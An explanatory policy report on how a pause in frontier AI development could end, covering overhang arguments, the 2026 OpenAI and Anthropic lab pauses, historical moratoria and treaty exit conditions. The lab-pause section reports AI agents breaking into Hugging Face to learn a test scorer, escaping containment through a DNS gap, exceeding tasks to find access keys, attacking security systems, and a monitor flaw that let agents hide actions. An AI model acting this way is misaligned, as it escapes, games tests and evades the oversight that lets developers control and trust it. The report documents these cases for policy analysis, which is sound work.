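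Governments could end a pause gradually by raising the limit a little at a time and testing the new models before raising it again. Suppose the number of chips doubles every six months, so that a 36-month pause leaves 64 times as many. If governments then let the largest permitted training run double every three months, the limit would need another three years to catch up, because the number of chips would keep growing. This works only if the agreement still holds. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, expected political pressure to prevent a gradual return. As countries outside the pause caught up, those inside would want to lift their restrictions as fast as possible. Her objection is strong against a pause that leaves out China but much weaker if China takes part.

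A limit on chip production directly reduces the overhang, because fewer chips accumulate during the halt. Plan A allows chips to be built and relies on each country being able to destroy the other's. Each would put its new data centres within easy reach of the other, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the destruction. If the United States cheated, China could either race with its data centres intact or see both countries lose theirs, along with the factories that could replace them. China might prefer to race, because over the years much of the economy would have come to depend on that equipment.

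The most important reply is that safety research during the halt could make even a sudden jump less dangerous. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the risk at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A joint pause of 24 months multiplies the chips by 16, but the chance of catastrophe still falls to 7%, from 80% in a race. This assumes that the country that finishes first can also end the danger from its rival. If the rival's programme runs to completion, the chance of catastrophe after the same pause is 79%.

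The model also assumes that safety research on frozen models is as productive in the last month as in the first. Belrose would dispute that, since she argued that researchers who worked before capable models existed had followed dead ends. For a similar reason, Plan A's co-author thinks a pause can leave the world worse off if it comes too early or governments manage it badly. But he gives a crude ten-year halt with strict limits on computation a 50% chance of leading to a very good future, compared with 20% for no slowdown and 95% for Plan A carried out well. These are the guesses of one person, who helped design the plan he rates highest. They suggest that someone can take overhang seriously and still prefer an imperfect halt to none.

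### Which halts these arguments count against

None of this poses much risk to a six-month pause that binds every major developer. In Gan's main example, the response window shrinks only from 12 months to 10.25. A stronger objection is that so short a pause achieves little, since many participants in the 2023 debate expected laboratories to need at least six months to prepare their next large training runs anyway.

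Under the same assumptions, a country that stops alone reaches its limit much earlier, because its rival overtakes it after 12 months without having to hide anything. In the 2023 debate, some people therefore favoured saving a unilateral pause until just before AI became dangerous and keeping it slightly shorter than the country's lead. Governments would have to know when AI will become dangerous and how long their lead is, and they are unlikely to know either precisely.

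Gan's clock and the overhang argument are strongest against a halt that lasts several years and leaves chip production unrestricted. Negotiators who want one would probably have to tighten inspections every year or limit chip production. A halt that also restricts chips and research avoids much of both problems, but the longer it lasts, the more time a secret project has to advance and the more likely the agreement is to collapse at some point.

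Plan A predicts that an indefinite halt would fall apart. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, warned that it might last far longer than its supporters intended, as some temporary moratoria have, and need increasingly harsh enforcement. Both outcomes are possible, and neither establishes when it would be safe to lift the halt. Plan A itself would let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers had still not learned to control more capable AI, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

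## How the laboratories' own pauses of 2026 ended

No government has yet halted frontier AI, so nobody knows from experience how such a halt would end. The closest cases are the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on parts of their own work in 2026.

Most of these pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July during an OpenAI hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently more to learn how the test's scorer worked than to steal its answers. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for similar cases, and it found three.

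The table lists halts to training and testing, and one halt to a release. In every case, the company that stopped also judged when it could restart.

| Company and judge | What it stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting | What was different afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees' use of a model built for long tasks | The model acted without permission | Over when OpenAI disclosed it on 20 July | New safeguards, tested on earlier misbehaviour | A monitor could pause the model's sessions |
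| OpenAI | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Hugging Face | Varied by job; many still stopped on 18 August | A review of each job | Stronger isolation |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face, and the hacking ability of a new model, Astra | Two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | Staff had 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert or stop the work |
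| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Stricter security for training |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | No live internet during training |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model strayed outside its authorised scope in tests | Still held back on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | No release yet to compare |
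| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Break-ins by Claude models | Over by 31 August | New practices for testers | Sealed environments and live monitoring |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | The same | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A working escape detector or a manual review | Software that blocked escape attempts |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

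The model built for long tasks had sometimes taken unwanted actions without asking the employees using it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this one to retain them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is the clearest restart test of the year because it used situations in which the old safeguards had failed, but it covered only misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

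After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one. On 7 August it said that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

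OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI described the two weeks in the past tense, so the pause had apparently ended before OpenAI announced it.

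The company used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run that used tools. It estimated that the monitoring would add about 20% to the computation that models use while being monitored. A two-week pause is about 4% of a year, so the monitoring may be a greater burden on the work it covers than the pause was.

OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered what it called more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI reported encouraging results from tests that gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But the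 paused run was for future versions of Astra, so these results were only indirect evidence about them.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in testing. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cited it as a model the company was holding back. Holding back a release protects outsiders from a model's mistakes, but it does not by itself stop the developer from training the model further.

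### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. The August requirements had not kept every model off the internet, though OpenAI said it contained the incident.

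At about the same time, news came out that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites and had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape, though some reports treated these episodes as the reason for it.

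OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Newspapers called this a pause in training, but "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. When OpenAI restarted, it said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It did not mention the earlier text-prediction stage of training, which needs no tools and may have continued throughout.

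During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. These let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI evidently exempted this work from the pause, since the agents were running on its strongest models and could not have attacked anything without tools. A treaty would need a similar exemption, and its drafters would have to prevent governments from using the exemption as cover for ordinary development.

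OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. It had promised to wait until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its tests had found no route online that agents could "trivially exploit" without being detected. That is a weaker standard than finding no route. A persistent agent might still find a difficult one, or might get online and act before anyone responded. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, which matter more if some escapes are likely to succeed.

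OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For the 22 days before that, anyone relying on its announcements would have thought the pause was still in force.

### Anthropic's narrower halts

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside tester had told the models that they had no internet access, but had left them connected by mistake. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

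Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended the reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and simulated surroundings in which a model practises) that it considered higher-risk. All the hacking tests and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, when the company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some environments were still suspended pending a manual review or a better version of the software that detects escape attempts.

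These halts were small enough to be consistent with Anthropic's public position. In mid-August, it had said its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic stopped training only on particular tasks, so it could continue training the models on others.

Anthropic had paused more thoroughly in the spring, before any of the break-ins. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and restored each one only after fixing it. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet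 exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were.

The freeze also exposed a weakness in manual review. Anthropic admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training for too long. In its later assessment of the incidents, the company wrote that its checks before release had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking task that a model cannot solve without going outside its instructions. The task should reveal the same behaviour if it recurs, but may miss a different failure.

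### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, eight days into its second pause, OpenAI proposed a general rule for restarting. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

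OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run training, and investigations when a model misbehaves. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes a rigorous argument difficult. During training, the model also keeps changing after someone has approved the safety case. A developer can partly address this by arguing that containment would hold whatever the model learned. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during training, but its red team had just broken through the containment.

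The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as PauseAI's treaty would. The main difference is that OpenAI would judge its own argument. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI published the proposal three days before training resumed, while it was still working on the framework. By 18 November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

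### Outside checks

In *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, the security commentator Matthew Rosenquist (2026) argued that repeated escapes showed that technically brilliant companies lacked enough cybersecurity experience. The DNS gap supports his argument, since it was a configuration error rather than a new kind of attack. OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It now says that Hugging Face showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and it has disconnected its training clusters from the internet.

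The best outside evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI replied that the findings had helped it strengthen its monitoring system and that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

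The evaluators reviewed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, so they could not establish whether OpenAI was ready to restart in August or October. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. The evaluators expected more openness in future reviews. Still, the pilot uncovered serious problems even though it had only two visitors, which is a good argument for having outsiders inspect the safeguards before a restart.

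### From one company to many

The pauses of 2026 weaken the claim that a laboratory cannot stop frontier training when competition is intense. OpenAI stopped twice in three months, while it and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. OpenAI says it will slow or stop again if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to give up much of its lead. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in all. If OpenAI was six months ahead of the nearest Chinese company, as MIRI estimated American laboratories were, and that company kept working throughout, the pauses would have used up about a seventh of OpenAI's lead. Anthropic was also holding back some of its training that summer. This does not show whether either company would stay stopped for a year while a rival overtook it.

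The companies also had their own reasons to stop. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, regulation and angry customers, and repairing the research systems was useful to OpenAI whatever its rivals did. An international halt would have to bind laboratories and governments that had suffered no incident and saw no benefit in waiting. They would also have to agree on what evidence would justify restarting, a decision OpenAI could make alone.

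Verification would be harder too. OpenAI knew which of its jobs had stopped during the two-week pause, but a foreign inspector without its job records could not have known there was a pause, because the company's chips could still run smaller training jobs and customer products.

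## What earlier moratoria led to

OpenAI could restart training once its own staff were satisfied, but the scientists and governments that halted gene splicing, nuclear tests, whaling and risky virus research also had to satisfy rivals, regulators or other countries. Some had arranged what would come next before they stopped, while others had only a date for more talks.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned him about it.

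In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter asked researchers only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, so much of the field could keep working.

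Berg and colleagues set no end date for the delay. They asked for it to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions has been achieved", which was a vague condition. But in the same letter they asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of such work, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting early the next year.

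The request had no legal force, and many scientists protested. Everyone still observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The meeting took place on schedule in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers and journalists. Time's *Doomsday* described the moratorium as "only a stopgap" until the meeting.

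The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. A laboratory could contain an experiment physically, with sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biologically, with weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and a few remained off limits. In June 1976 NIH turned these principles into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. It began to loosen them within a few years, as evidence grew that the early fears had been exaggerated.

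The guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. The draft was still under consideration in late November, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes for its researchers.

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging precedent for a short pause, but the scientists gave up little. They stopped only some experiments, for seven months. The technique had no practical applications yet, according to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, so nobody was losing sales. The organisers also wanted to get back to work, which gave them a strong reason to finish the rules quickly.

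Critics have objected that the people who wrote the rules would also have to follow them, and that the organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda. In July 1976, two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of ordinary residents studied the question for several months and recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. The panel is a small precedent for the citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug wants for AI, though it only had to judge a few laboratories in one city.

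### The nuclear test halt of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. Britain did the same. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped too. The three governments had no treaty or inspectors and relied on public statements and the hope that the talks would succeed.

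The talks stalled over inspection. Monitors could detect atmospheric explosions from far away, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders regarded such visits as spying. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. After that, each side was only waiting to see what the other did. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

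On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. It carried out dozens more tests that autumn, including the largest explosion ever set off. The United States restarted underground tests within two weeks, and in 1962 the two countries held more tests than in any year before or since. Weapons designers had kept working during the moratorium, so both sides had new designs ready to test. This was a case of overhang, although worsening relations over Berlin also drove the burst of testing.

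After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a nuclear test ban. By then the two sides were close on inspections, with the Americans asking for seven a year and the Soviets offering two or three, but neither would move further. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it in under two weeks. This partial ban needed no inspections because it covered only tests that each country could already detect from outside the other's territory.

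### The American law of 1992

By 1992 the Cold War was over and Russia had stopped testing nuclear weapons. In August the US Senate voted to suspend American tests for nine months and eventually end them. Seventeen Republicans joined 51 Democrats in the 68 to 26 vote, enough to override a veto, the Los Angeles Times reported in *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. President Bush opposed the halt but signed it into law that October as part of a bill that also funded a huge particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

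This law set out what would follow the halt. The Congressional Record of August 1992 shows that the senators used Congress's control of spending: no money could go to a nuclear test unless the law permitted it. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* summarises the timetable:

- for nine months, no tests at all;
- for the next three and a quarter years, up to 15 tests, to check that existing weapons were safe and reliable;
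- after 30 September 1996, no underground tests.

Under the final law, the prohibition would end if "a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", according to the notes to the U.S. Code. Congress also told the president to plan for a worldwide ban by the same deadline. The Independent pointed out that the halt was in practice binding on Britain too, because Britain tested its weapons in Nevada.

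The weapons laboratories never conducted the 15 tests they were allowed. President Clinton extended the moratorium on nuclear testing in July 1993 and kept extending it while diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1996 some senators tried to loosen the September deadline. The administration replied in a letter, printed in the Congressional Record, that their amendment might derail the talks just as a global ban was within reach. Countries began signing the treaty that September.

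The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force. First, 44 named countries with nuclear reactors must all ratify it. Eight have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999; China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it; and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. A worldwide sensor network already monitors for explosions and detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

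India's nuclear test in May 1998 triggered an exception in the 1992 American law, which from that day no longer prohibited American tests. The government still did not resume them. It had started an expensive programme of computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check its ageing weapons. It also had far more test data than any rival, so a general return to testing would have helped other countries more. These two factors probably did more to sustain the halt than the unratified test-ban treaty did.

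The halt in nuclear testing is less secure than it was. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a small secret test in 2020, which China denied. If governments cannot settle whether a very small explosion took place, they can suspect each other of cheating despite having sensors all over the world.

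### Commercial whaling

*International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993) describes how Antarctic whaling companies made agreements among themselves before governments took over. In 1946 governments signed a convention that set up the International Whaling Commission to limit catches. For decades the limits were too high, and whalers depleted one species after another.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce catch limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985/86 season, which gave whaling countries more than three years to prepare. The new paragraph, in the commission's *Amendments to the Schedule*, did not describe the halt as permanent. The commission promised to assess the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider setting other catch limits.

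A review date did little to end the halt, because the commission can change a catch limit only with three-quarters of the votes cast for or against. The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions, which was one vote more than it needed. Under the same rule, if 32 countries voted on a proposal to allow whaling again, nine could defeat it and keep the limit at zero.

The scientists did most of what the commission had asked. They designed a formula that calculates a catch limit from estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches. It allows for errors in both, and it sets the limit at zero if a stock has fallen below 54% of its original size. They tested it in computer simulations, some with wrong data, to see whether it would still protect the whales. The commission accepted the formula in 1994.

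The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* explains that members had agreed not to lift the halt to commercial whaling until they had an inspection and observation scheme. They set up a working group for it in 1994. The Commission's *Annual Report 1999* still listed the scheme as unfinished, and in 2006 the members acknowledged that their talks had reached an impasse. They disagreed about who would pay for observers, how to trace whale meat to market, and whether completing the scheme would automatically end the moratorium. Some governments opposed commercial whaling however many whales there were, so they were content to leave the scheme unfinished.

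Whaling countries found ways to continue despite the moratorium. In 1992 the commission voted 16 to 1, with 11 abstentions, to go on developing its management scheme. Norway, which wanted the moratorium to end immediately, cast the only vote against, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Norway was not legally bound by the moratorium because it had objected to it, as the convention allowed, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. *Whales for missiles*, from the animal advocacy newspaper Animal People, accused Norway and Japan of killing whales for "research" and selling the meat. The convention allows whaling for research, but in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify.

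In 2018 Japan proposed a return to limited commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the commission on 30 June 2019 and restarted commercial hunting in its own waters the next day, but gave up its Antarctic hunts. The moratorium remains in force for members that have not opted out. Several whale populations have recovered well, including many humpbacks, so conservationists can fairly call the moratorium a success. Governments still disagree about whether anyone should hunt whales that are no longer scarce, the question the review was supposed to address.

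### Research on dangerous viruses

In gain-of-function experiments, virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them more dangerous. Critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped one type of these experiments in January 2012, after two teams had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

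The US government imposed a broader pause in October 2014, covering experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS (Reason, 2025). The government withheld new funding and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily while an advisory board considered the risks. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework under which a panel of officials would review proposals to create or use potential pandemic viruses before the department funded them. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, and critics complained that it worked in secret and that too many experiments never reached it.

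The Biden administration wrote a wider policy in 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 5 May, after universities had already prepared for the 2024 rules, Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace them within 120 days. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research "at least until" the new policy was complete.

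Officials missed the deadline of 2 September 2025, and the order did not provide for funding to restart if they were late. One of the people Reason interviewed saw no practical reason for the delay. The new rules, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), are dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. They replace the 2017 and 2024 policies and divide the suspended work into two groups.

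The pause has become a funding ban for experiments that meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Experiments that only might produce a more dangerous agent can be funded again, but a single independent body must first confirm that they fall outside the prohibited category. It should normally make its recommendation within 90 days. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the old rules relied on a list of agents, while the new ones are based on an experiment's possible consequences. That should make it harder to avoid review by choosing an unlisted virus, but it will also leave more room for scientists and officials to disagree.

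NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspension in place until the funding agencies had issued detailed guidance and the review body existed. The body was due by 18 October 2026. The policy gives 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another, so the guidance was due either on 17 November or in mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School listed no such guidance from NIH and told its researchers that the projects were still paused, nearly 19 months after Trump's order.

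Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports the main objection to the ban, that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. If so, the delay does harm, though less visibly than a laboratory accident would. The ban also has a gap. It works by controlling federal money, so a laboratory that receives none can continue, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such work would take a new law.

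### Comparing the arrangements

| Halt | End date set at the start | Who would review it | If nobody agreed on what came next | Planned successor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None, but a conference early in 1975 | Scientists, then an NIH committee | Unclear, since the halt was voluntary | Safety guidelines | Most work resumed after 7 months; US guidelines in 1976 |
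| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, later extended | Negotiators from the three governments | Each country could resume | A complete test ban | Soviet tests in 1961; partial treaty in 1963 |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Nine months | The president and Congress | Up to 15 tests, then none unless another country tested | A worldwide ban | None of the 15 tests took place; treaty signed in 1996 but not in force |
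| Commercial whaling, 1982 | None; assessment by 1990 | The whaling commission | Limits stayed at zero | New catch limits | Formula in 1994, no inspection scheme, moratorium still in force |
| Virus research, 2014 | None | Government advisers | The pause continued | A new funding policy | Funding resumed in 2017 under a review framework |
| Virus research, 2025 | None; new policy due in 120 days | The White House science office | The suspension continued | A stricter funding policy | Policy in July 2026; projects still paused in late November |

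In these cases, the review date mattered less than the rule for what would happen if the review failed. The whaling commission had a 1990 deadline but kept the same catch limit, because changing it required a large majority. The Soviet Union needed nobody's consent to resume nuclear testing in 1961. Campaigners who want an AI pause to last would prefer the whaling rule, but a laboratory asked to accept a three-year pause would notice that the same rule could keep it closed for forty years.

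It also mattered whether the people writing the rules to replace a moratorium wanted the activity to resume. Berg and his colleagues did, and they kept to their timetable. The officials who had to write a new virus policy by September 2025 lost nothing when they missed that deadline, and some whaling commissioners preferred delay. An AI treaty might have the same problem if a government that was behind in the race could keep the leaders stopped by never approving inspection standards.

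Several halts ended with some forms of the activity allowed and others still restricted. Governments permitted underground nuclear tests but not atmospheric ones, and American officials will fund some virus experiments but not others. If an AI pause ended this way, governments might allow medical systems first and keep restricting general-purpose training. This would be harder than separating two kinds of nuclear test, because the same large model can be used for both medical research and hacking.

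Six halts are too few to support a general rule, and choosing well-known ones leaves out moratoria that failed quickly or that nobody obeyed. The technologies also differ a lot from each other and from AI. In 1974, a few dozen laboratories could splice genes, and the work cost little and had no customers waiting for it. Only a handful of states could test nuclear weapons, and an explosion is much easier to detect than a training run. Whaling was a shrinking industry that most countries had already left, whereas frontier AI earns its developers tens of billions of dollars a year and is still growing fast.

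The whaling moratorium weakens the common objection that a halt must collapse if nobody has agreed on what replaces it. The moratorium has lasted forty years without a successor. But the countries that most wanted to hunt whales either opted out or left the International Whaling Commission. Whales could survive a few hunts by Norway and Japan, whereas campaigners believe one determined AI developer outside a pause agreement could be enough to cause the disaster they fear.

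## Deciding when a halt ends

The whaling moratorium continued past its review date because of its default rule, which determines what happens if the parties can't agree by that date. The parties to an AI halt would also have to choose a default rule, along with an exit condition, which states what must be true before they relax or lift the halt.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) examines a cap on training computation. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed the agreement, that some weaker countries outside it could still develop frontier AI, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. The parties would relax the halt by raising the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would end the halt in practice.

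### What earlier treaties say about their own end

Finke surveyed eight agreements or families of agreements and found that none gives criteria for ending the whole treaty. Mostly they explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. The survey covered the START treaties on nuclear weapons, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the treaties that protect the ozone layer.

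Some arms control treaties set an end date, but reaching that date doesn't show that the danger has passed. New START ran for ten years plus a single extension of five. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years before its members made it permanent in 1995. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either country could leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States did so in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise its departure.

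The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of five powers. Finke gives its minimum term as about 14 years, but then wrongly writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period. Under Article XXIII, the treaty would last until 31 December 1936, and would continue after that until two years after a member gave notice. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) announced on 29 December 1934 that the United States had received Japan's notice that day, less than 13 years after the signing and two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explains that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system, which allowed it three tons of battleship for every five that the United States or Britain could have.

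Japan's notice ended the treaty for all five powers. Finke cites the treaty's "relative success" as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop frontier AI. But the treaty bound its members only for a minimum term, although they could suspend most of their obligations in wartime, and after that any one of them could end it for everybody. It is a better precedent for a fixed minimum term than for an agreement without an exit.

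### Four standards for an exit condition

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a halt by four standards. An accurate condition tracks whether the risks have fallen, even when companies work hard to satisfy its wording or someone wants to keep the halt in place. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. A condition should also preserve national sovereignty, because a government with no lawful way out may cheat. Finally, it should have a good record in earlier treaties.

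When these standards conflict, Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that governments willing to sign would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A president who calls the danger a hoax would presumably put sovereignty first.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
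| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety, judged by experts or tests | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Conditions left to a new body | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

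### Exits that need no proof of safety

Some people think nobody should ever develop AI beyond a certain level, so they see no need for a way to end a halt. Even so, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty imposing a halt could end it if they all consented. If the treaty didn't mention withdrawal, one country could leave only if the parties had intended to allow it, the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw, or circumstances had changed fundamentally.

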